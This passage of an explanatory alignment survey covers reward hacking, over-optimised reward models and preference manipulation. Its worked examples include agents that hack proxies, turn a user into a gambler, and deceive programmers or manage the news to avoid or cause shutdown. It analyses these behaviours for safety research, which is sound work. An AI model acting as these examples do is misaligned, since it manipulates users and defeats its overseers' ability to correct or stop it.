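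A small error can still be large compared with what is at stake. Suppose an agent manages a woman's savings so that she can travel. A trip is worth 100 to her, but she needs 1,000 days to save for each one, so travelling whenever she can is worth an average of 0.1 a day. If the proxy also assigns 0.2 to every day her account is full, the agent maximises the proxy by never spending the money. She loses only 0.1 a day, well within the bound of 0.4, but that is all she could have gained. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses errors of this kind, where a proxy rewards something that is valuable only as a means.

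The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable, though Großmann cites it as one reason to think so. A pair of reward functions can be hackable without any agent hacking the proxy or losing much. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if the robot could have solved climate change instead. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

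### Proxies that leave something out

Large errors can arise when a proxy omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes and a person who always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. The proxy counts only some of these attributes, and a robot gradually changes the world to maximise the proxy.

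Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and high well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
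|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot improves matters, because the resources it takes from well-being do more good as revenue. Later it makes matters worse, because the resources it takes from diversity and well-being would have done more good there.

In this example the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when the damage has no limit. They require that, for any level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a bounded set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level, however low, maximising the proxy pushes the person's utility below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

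The requirement holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. It fails if revenue and well-being are equally valuable at every level and always trade one for one, because the robot could then exchange well-being for revenue forever without making the person worse off.

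The 2e bound offers no protection when the damage is unlimited. If a proxy ignores well-being, its error relative to the true utility grows without limit as well-being falls, so no finite e covers every outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

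Their other remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy. At each stage she includes the attributes where a small increase in resources would benefit her most. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts, she can make each stage an improvement until the most valuable attributes are about equally worth increasing. If the robot might waste resources, she can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off at once. The robot must also let her change the proxy, and an agent that maximises its current proxy may have a reason to resist this. Her preferences stay fixed throughout, so the updates are needed only because the proxy is incomplete.

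Combining the remedies takes the robot to the best possible state. From the start in the table, she could ask it to increase the sum of revenue and well-being while keeping engagement and diversity at 5. It would move revenue and well-being to 5 each, which gives the maximum true utility of 20.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that large errors are hard to avoid with any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. It compares an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but safe, with a superintelligent one that maximises a randomly chosen reward function. The superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world, because most outcomes that score highly on an arbitrary function look nothing like the world people want.

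They ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to prevent this. In a simplified version of their model, each outcome has a small probability of being safe, independently of the others, and the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a proxy that leads to a safe outcome at least half the time must contain about four million bits, or roughly four bits for each of a million contingencies.

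Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but the number grows as particular outcomes become harder to bring about. Marklund and colleagues think that specifying one realistic outcome, such as everything that will happen to a company's software, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also consider grouping equally good outcomes, and argue that this helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This argument seems doubtful for broad groups. A doctor can often bring about some future in which the patient is cured, even though nobody can bring about one exact future for her, day by day. Marklund and colleagues could reply that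 two futures in which she is cured may differ in many other things people care about.

### Over-optimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a learned proxy. The experiments used one reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model's answers against these proxies. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, continued optimisation eventually lowered the answers' scores on the original reward model.

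For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score rises to about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back at zero when d is 7.4.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) found the pattern very consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

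In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, and recorded the highest true score each proxy reached.

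This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The experiments used a model as the judge, so they don't directly show how fast human feedback would run out.

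Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the gain can't exceed a limit proportional to the square root of either roughly log M or the distance the policy may move from its starting point, whichever is smaller. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is about 1.2 for choosing the best of 8 answers and 8 for choosing the best of 8,192. Beyond a distance of about log M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit errors in the proxy.

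But an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions.

The proofs by Aouad and colleagues suggest one way to avoid a decline. They use a proxy that scores each answer by its average true reward, given people's comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so maximising the proxy more thoroughly does no harm on average. An expected-utility maximiser that is uncertain what people want can average over the possibilities in the same way, but it needs sensible starting probabilities. An ordinary reward model lacks this guarantee because it may score answers far too highly if they are unlike those people compared.

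Best-of-n sampling only picks the highest-scoring of n answers, but the answers it picks can still get worse when n is large enough. The experiments therefore don't need an agent that maximises expected utility in any deeper sense.

### Optimising less

Limiting the search can help because large errors are often rare. Suppose one answer in a million is nonsense to which the reward model mistakenly gives its highest score. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers will produce nonsense about once in 100,000 attempts, while choosing from ten million will almost always produce it. A developer who stops the search early gets most of the benefit of choosing good answers with little risk of choosing nonsense.

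A quantilizer limits the search more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Skalse and colleagues list it among the alternatives to maximising reward. It chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of what a trusted policy would do, instead of taking the best option. No option is then more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the nonsense appears at most once in 100,000 choices. The guarantee depends on how good the trusted policy is, and a system that makes millions of choices will still produce some nonsense.

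Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, limited optimisation of a proxy can beat the best policy available without any information about preferences or the environment. This holds however little information the proxy contains. But their theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and strength of optimisation exist, not how to find them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that is easier for designers to use. They start from a trusted policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when they trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

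If r is the correlation under the trusted policy, and we measure gains in standard deviations under that policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy reaches situations and takes actions that are rare under the trusted one. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the trusted one.

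Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions instead. This can fail when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted policy took similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can almost never guarantee an improvement, and they tested both kinds of penalty in simulations. The table gives the true reward for each task. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

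| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy without a penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on situations reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Diabetes care | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

These results use the best strength for each type of penalty. Designers who could not observe the true reward would have to estimate the right strength. The two types of penalty are equivalent for chatbots that give a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

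Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hacked only if maximising it does worse than the trusted policy. This is easier to avoid than hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy and proves a result that rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, staying close to a trusted policy doesn't prevent hacking, since even a small neighbourhood of policies contains an open set, but it can keep the losses small.

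Stopping early also works only if the first steps increase the true reward. If the true reward falls from the start, as in one of the cases Khalaf and colleagues describe, it is better not to optimise at all.

Staying close to what people already do also limits how much an agent can help. Marklund and colleagues point out that very capable systems are promising because they could do things that people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the new policy never does anything the trusted policy would never do. If the patient's best chance is a treatment that no doctor has tried, the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that gives it to her.

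## Preferences that change, or that the agent can change

Most people in the examples so far have kept the same preferences, but real people's preferences often change, as the patient's might after a year of living with her illness. The agent may itself cause the change, since an assistant that talks to someone every day can affect what she wants.

A person's choices can change while her preferences stay the same. Someone who wants breakfast at eight but not at nine, because she has eaten, may have had the same ranking all along. Someone who stops taking a drug after reading that it doesn't work has changed her beliefs. One utility function can cover both cases if it accounts for her circumstances and information. The hard cases are those in which a person ranks the same fully described outcomes differently at different times.

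### What "fixed" can mean

Suppose an agent recommends activities to a woman who values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of gambling at 2. The agent could copy her current utilities and keep using them as its target. If she later comes, on her own, to value gambling at 9 and reading at 3, the agent will keep recommending reading.

Thornley describes this danger using the philosophers' distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* wants. An agent aligned *de re* serves the particular things we now want, such as reading. An agent aligned *de dicto* serves whatever we want, so its aims change when our wants do. Thornley thinks we might manage only *de re* alignment, which is one of his reasons for wanting a shutdown button that would let people replace such an agent.

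The target could instead be a fixed rule whose results change as her preferences do, such as "find out what she wants at each time and serve that". But people sometimes want to bind their future selves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An agent that follows her latest wishes orders the food, even though she had asked it to refuse such requests.

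A third possibility is to fix the reader's ranking of whole lives, including how her preferences might change. She might be happy to outgrow books but not want somebody to talk her out of them.

### An agent that can alter her

Suppose the agent could turn the reader into a gambler through months of well-chosen recommendations. She would then value gambling at 9 and reading at 3, and would gamble every evening.

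An agent that serves her present utilities won't change her preferences, because by those utilities the change would replace evenings worth 6 with evenings worth 2. But the change would raise her final satisfaction from 6 to 9, so an agent that maximises final satisfaction will make it.

The rule about serving what she wants at each time is ambiguous. If the agent judges each evening by the values she has on that evening, it gains by changing her values. If it always acts on her current preferences about her whole future, it doesn't change her values, and it helps her gamble if they change on their own. But it also has a reason to prevent that change. She currently values a future of gambling less than a future of reading, so the agent might hide anything that could interest her in casinos.

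The comparison of 9 with 6 also assumes that her utilities before and after the change are on the same scale. As with Ann and Ben, the preferences don't determine a common scale. If we halve the gambler's utilities, gambling is worth only 4.5, and an agent that maximises final satisfaction leaves her alone.

### A model of changing rewards

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action affects both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so she can evaluate the same event differently when her cognitive state changes.

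Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The reader's situation is ambiguous, because the reader and the gambler disagree about how to spend the evenings. A designer who wants an optimal policy must choose a utility function U over whole histories, which record every state, action and cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such choices.

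| Notion of alignment | What judges each step | An example where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reward function she has at that step | Turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who enjoys it |
| Final | The reward function she ends up with | Does the same, even with only one step to plan for |
| Initial | The reward function she starts with | Pushes a man into a career he will hate |
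| Natural shifts | The reward functions she would have had without the agent | Pushes him into the same career |
| Myopic | Her present reward function, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait that destroys her trust |
| Privileged | One reward function that the designer selects | Depends on selecting the right one |
| Constrained real-time | The reward function she has at that step, with no influence allowed | Often does nothing |
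| Unambiguous improvement | Every reward function she could have, each with a veto | Often does nothing |

The career example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that an agent can change people even when it ignores their future preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant pushes him to become one, he will come to dislike being a poet and rate it at −10 per step. But under the initial notion, only his original ambition counts, so the agent makes him a poet and keeps him one.

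The last notion in the table allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. If several policies pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy beats under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This agent wouldn't turn the reader into a gambler, because the reader would object. It could still mend her roof, which both the reader and the gambler would welcome. But a more capable agent can change her preferences in more ways, and each added reward function can rule out more policies. For example, an agent that could make her like a leaking roof would not be allowed to mend it.

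Carroll and colleagues also compare the notions with existing methods, under simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems trained over long periods on clicks come closest to the real-time notion, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training on human feedback usually resembles the final notion, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering the judge or hiding information. Training a reward model first and then optimising a chatbot against it over long conversations would resemble the initial notion.

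### What is proved, and what rests on examples

One theorem explains why the real-time notion tends to reward influence. It covers cases with finitely many states and deterministic actions, where the person has two possible reward functions, only the agent can move her from one to the other, and the change is permanent. If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward by changing her than by never doing so, and it plans far enough ahead, then every policy that maximises the real-time total changes her.

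The reason is that changing her harms her once, while the gain keeps growing. Suppose the reader would hate the process so much that the evening it happens is worth −40 to her, but every later evening is worth 9 instead of 6. Over n evenings, leaving her alone gives 6n and altering her gives 9(n − 1) − 40. Leaving her alone is better for her over 16 evenings (96 against 95), but altering her is better over 17 (104 against 102).

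An agent that planned only 16 evenings ahead would therefore leave her alone, but short planning encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately, but users later stop trusting the recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues' main conclusion is that each of the eight notions either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. They support it with small invented examples, not a theorem of this kind. One example is enough to show that a notion can fail, but the examples don't show that every possible notion fails, or how often these eight would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

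Deciding what counts as failure also takes a moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues rate each notion's policy in five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and warn that readers may disagree. They never rate the policy of either cautious notion as undesirable. The objection to these two notions is that they would give up benefits in other cases, such as teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which people use partly in order to change. That seems right, but because it relies on cases outside the five examples, the evidence that these notions are too cautious is weaker than the evidence that others allow unwanted influence.

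Another argument compares two cases with the same numerical ratings. Bob rates each step at 10 if a recommender leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. After the theories change his preferences, he rates being left alone at −100 and seeing the theories at 100. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Before and after the nudges energise her, she rates them as Bob rates the conspiracy theories, and she rates being left alone as he does. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the ratings can do both.

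Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on what the description leaves out. If the model included the fact that the theories were false, or that Diana had signed up for a trainer, a rule could treat the two cases differently. They reply that designers can't expect to include everything that matters morally in every situation.

### Whose utility counts

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do when her choice will change what she values. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that she use a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. This resembles Harsanyi's sum of different people's utilities, but combines the utilities of one person at different times.

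Leaving past selves aside, suppose the agent gives the reader's present utilities a weight of w and her future ones a weight of 1 − w. If it leaves her alone, both sets of utilities put her evenings at 6, so the average is 6. If it alters her, the average is

2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w,

which is more than 6 only if w is below 3/7. An agent that gives her present self at least 43 per cent of the weight therefore leaves her alone. But someone has to choose that weight, and the calculation again assumes a common scale.

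L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone who has never had a child can't know what it would be like for her to have one, and that having one may also change what she cares about. So she can't work out her utility for parenthood by imagining it. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

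An agent might know more than she does, because it could have records of thousands of people who made the same choice. It could predict quite accurately that she would be glad afterwards. But her gladness wouldn't show how much her future self's opinion should count, since the altered gambler would be glad too.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

None of this prevents an expected-utility maximiser from serving someone whose preferences change. The outcomes in its utility function can be whole histories, including how the person came to want what she wants. Suppose the reader has these utilities:

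| History | Her utility |
|---|---|
| She goes on reading | 6 |
| She takes up gambling by herself, and the agent helps her | 6 |
| She would have taken up gambling, but the agent secretly prevents it | 4 |
| She takes up gambling by herself, and the agent keeps promoting books | 3 |
| The agent turns her into a gambler | 0 |

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that she will take up gambling if the agent leaves her alone. Leaving her alone and then helping with whatever she wants is worth 6. Secretly preventing any change is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and promoting books whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. Turning her into a gambler is worth 0. So an agent that maximises this function adapts to changes in her preferences without causing or preventing them. Its utility function never changes, and it satisfies all four axioms.

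Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen U, the problem can always be turned into an ordinary one with a single, unchanging reward function. Their proof adds the full history to the state, sets every reward to zero until the end, and then gives a reward of U(history). The total reward of any history is then U, so the best policies stay the same. They point out that this doesn't help to choose U.

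The method can also express the reader's objection to a change in θ itself. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model gives her no direct way to do this, because each reward function R_θ evaluates states and actions. A utility function over histories can include the objection because the history records her cognitive states.

The reader's ranking of histories may change too. If the agent turned her into a gambler, she might then rate that history 9 instead of 0. A designer could have the agent use the ranking she held before it had any influence on her, or one she would accept after reflection. Either choice is a moral decision about whom to serve. A rule-following agent with no utility function would need the same decision before it could know whether to alter her.

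The table also relies on a distinction between her changing by herself and the agent changing her. Carroll and colleagues draw it by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It is easy to imagine a personal trainer doing nothing, but when a service chooses what someone reads every morning, any selection will influence her, and it is unclear which one would count as doing nothing.

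### Values that AI systems help to shape

The same problem can affect a whole society. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day might gradually become more willing to let them act independently. A system that acts too independently by today's standards could then later count as aligned. As evidence that values change, Großmann points to how far views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have moved within decades. Großmann offers no measurements of how much AI systems contribute, so the argument makes the shift plausible but doesn't show that it is large.

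*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of an assistant trained to get a user's consent, by which its designers mean explicit approval, before it does anything important. The assistant learns to build emotional rapport because trusting users are easier to help, and people then approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant has obtained consent in the sense its designers meant, but perhaps not in a sense that protects anyone's autonomy.

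Spizzirri concludes that no fixed reward function, utility function or list of principles can keep an agent aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. The fault lies in closing the specification, which means its designers fix it and it stops responding to the people it is supposed to serve. The argument combines three older problems. Facts about what people choose don't entail what ought to happen. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure. And powerful AI systems change the world in ways that change what words like "consent" mean.

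Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that under a closed specification they undermine one another. Learning values from behaviour works only if the behaviour points to one consistent target, and conflicting values prevent that. Weighing conflicting values requires a reason for choosing the weights, and behaviour can't supply one. Both remedies also work only if the concepts involved keep their meaning.

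Spizzirri calls the prediction that closed systems will fail "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty", and the three problems don't prove it. Because behaviour doesn't entail values, designers need further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also shows, but some of those assumptions could be correct. An agent can respect every preference a person does have even when values lack a common measure, as the weighted sums of total and average welfare showed. And a designer could define consent as what the user would approve if she knew how the assistant had won her trust. Spizzirri can answer that nobody will foresee every such case, which is a reasonable prediction about designers but doesn't follow from the three problems either.

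The distinction between open and closed specifications is also less clear than the argument needs. Spizzirri counts a system as closed if its own operation can revise neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret values. Suppose an agent asks the reader every evening what she now values and what she means by it, and then acts on her answers. The agent is open if we describe it as getting a new objective each evening, but closed if we describe its objective as always serving her answers. Every policy maximises some fixed utility function over histories, so even the most open agent can be described as closed. Spizzirri could reply that the distinction concerns how a system works inside, for example whether talking to people rewrites its stored goals. Engineers could test for that, but the distinction would then no longer count against utility functions as such.

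Openness also doesn't solve the influence problem. Spizzirri accepts that an open system's values might drift from ours or that somebody might manipulate their development, but argues that people can watch for this, much as they watch a child's moral development and step in when it goes wrong. Parents can do this partly because a small child has limited power to change what they think is right. But the agent that turned the reader into a gambler changed the preferences she would use to judge it, so she would say it had done well.

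## The shutdown theorems

People who can switch an agent off can limit the harm it does when its utility function is wrong or out of date. But the agent may have a reason to stop them, because an agent pursuing almost any goal expects to achieve less of it if someone switches it off. Similarly, the agent that rated "no change" at 0.75 did better, by its own ratings, if nobody reset it.

### What a corrigible agent would do

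In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it. Such an agent must at least let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or tell the programmers about the damage. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, so any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

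Soares and colleagues argue against trying to get this by adding penalties for deception to an ordinary utility function. They say the agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

They also doubt that it is enough to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, because the programmers may have made a mistake in how the agent is supposed to resolve the uncertainty. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve. It might find out which drugs satisfy people most, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. (Under other assumptions, uncertainty does give an agent a reason to defer to people.)

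To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
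- Otherwise, it maximises its ordinary utility function.

### Balancing two utility functions

The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary utility function until someone presses the shutdown button, and then a second one that rewards shutting down. The agent will then shut down when someone presses the button. The difficulty is deciding how large the reward should be.

Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10, and its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if it does nothing to stop them. It could reduce that probability to 0.1 by deceiving them, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth c, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c if it does nothing and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c if it deceives them. Deception has the higher expected utility whenever c is below 7.75.

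A large reward causes the opposite problem. If the agent could raise the probability of the button being pressed to 0.9 for the same loss of utility, doing so would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better than doing nothing whenever c is above 10.25. An agent that can't reach the button might then do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that an agent that wants to shut down would be safer than it sounds, because it would press its own shutdown button if it could reach it. An agent that escaped human control would therefore shut down instead of harming people. The article also discusses the worry that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, and concludes that this is not so serious.

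In the example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 leaves the agent with no reason to interfere. The range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by interfering, and when it loses none, only a reward of exactly 10 works. Even that reward works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If good luck makes its work worth 50, it will again benefit from keeping people away from the button.

### Utility indifference

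The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the reward automatically, a technique called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility after someone presses the button is the shutdown utility plus a correction term

f(a) = E[ordinary utility | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | pressed, a],

where a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone will press the button, and E stands for the expected value. If the agent's work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the correction is 6 and both cases are worth 10. If its work becomes worth 50, the correction rises to 46.

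Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any value merely to change the probability that someone presses the button. For example, if deceiving the programmers would reduce the value of its work from 10 to 9, the correction would make the outcome worth 9 whether or not someone pressed the button, so the agent would do better not to deceive them. The agent also still shuts down when someone presses the button. By then no action can change the correction, so the agent takes the action with the highest shutdown utility.

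But they also found two faults. The first is that the agent may not make other machines obey the button. Suppose it is writing software to control the cranes and diggers on a building site. Adding a function that stops them when someone presses the button would take a little more work and lower the agent's utility by 0.01. Without that function, the machines will keep running after someone presses the button, which is worth −1,000 by the shutdown utility. But the correction grows to make up for the whole loss, so the agent leaves the function out, because doing so is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, while including it is worth 9.99.

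The second fault is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it will toss a coin that is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If it just watches the coin land, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given that nobody presses it would be 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", and they point out that an agent without access to its button might instead commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would press the button.

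They think the second fault may be fixable by having the agent calculate what would happen if someone pressed the button, instead of what it should expect given that someone does. The first seems harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids it but makes the agent act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. Two of the five requirements also conflict. An agent that spends effort keeping other machines under control isn't purely maximising its ordinary utility function, and nobody has settled how much effort it should spend.

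### Thornley's first theorem

These results concern particular utility functions, so someone might still find a better one. Thornley proves three theorems that apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the setting of the first theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These actions change how likely people are to press the button and nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

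- Option set independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and uses this to work out what each of its present actions leads to.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it considers them equally good.
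- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between things the agent considers equally good doesn't make a lottery better or worse.
- Transitivity, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause them to press it if it prefers the outcome in which they do.

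Suppose the unpressed outcome is worth 10 to an agent and the pressed outcome 4.

| Action | Chance that someone presses the button | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

The agent chooses to prevent. The proof follows the same reasoning without the utilities. Backward induction implies that the agent treats each action as a mixture of the pressed and unpressed outcomes. The two indifference conditions imply that each outcome is equally good whichever action led to it. The actions therefore differ only in the probability of the outcome the agent prefers, and the better chances condition implies that the agent chooses the action that makes this outcome most likely.

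The theorem assumes that interfering does not itself lower the agent's utility. With these utilities, the agent would still interfere if doing so lowered its utility by any amount less than 9.4 − 7 = 2.4.

### Why a useful agent will usually have a preference

The first theorem doesn't apply if the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Thornley's second theorem shows why this indifference is hard to achieve. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. It then also prefers to Y anything it prefers to X, and likes less than Y anything it likes less than X.

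So any small change to one of the options breaks the tie. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might run for a short or long time and discover from zero to five facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with five facts and a long run with three. Then it prefers a long run with four facts to the short run with five, and prefers the short run with five to a long run with two.

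For each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent values equally. So of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent is indifferent about at most six. In the other 30 or more it has a preference, and it can often get the run it prefers by interfering with the button. An agent that made fewer distinctions would have fewer such preferences, but it would be less useful, since it wouldn't reliably choose five facts over four.

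Armstrong's correction term avoids this result by violating option set independence, because the value it gives to shutting down depends on the agent's other options. An agent with preferential gaps would avoid the result by violating completeness, an approach Thornley himself has pursued.

### Patience

Interfering with a button usually takes time and effort, so agents might rarely do it. The third theorem concerns how much they would give up to interfere. It keeps the second theorem's conditions and adds two more.

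The first, called Pareto indifference, assumes that a number represents how well the agent does at each step. The agent considers two courses of events equally good if they have the same numbers at every step and shutdown comes at the same time in both. The second, patience, requires some course of events from which the agent would give up a certain amount at an early step to gain enough at a later one. From that same course of events, the agent must also refuse the same amount extra early on if taking it meant losing enough later.

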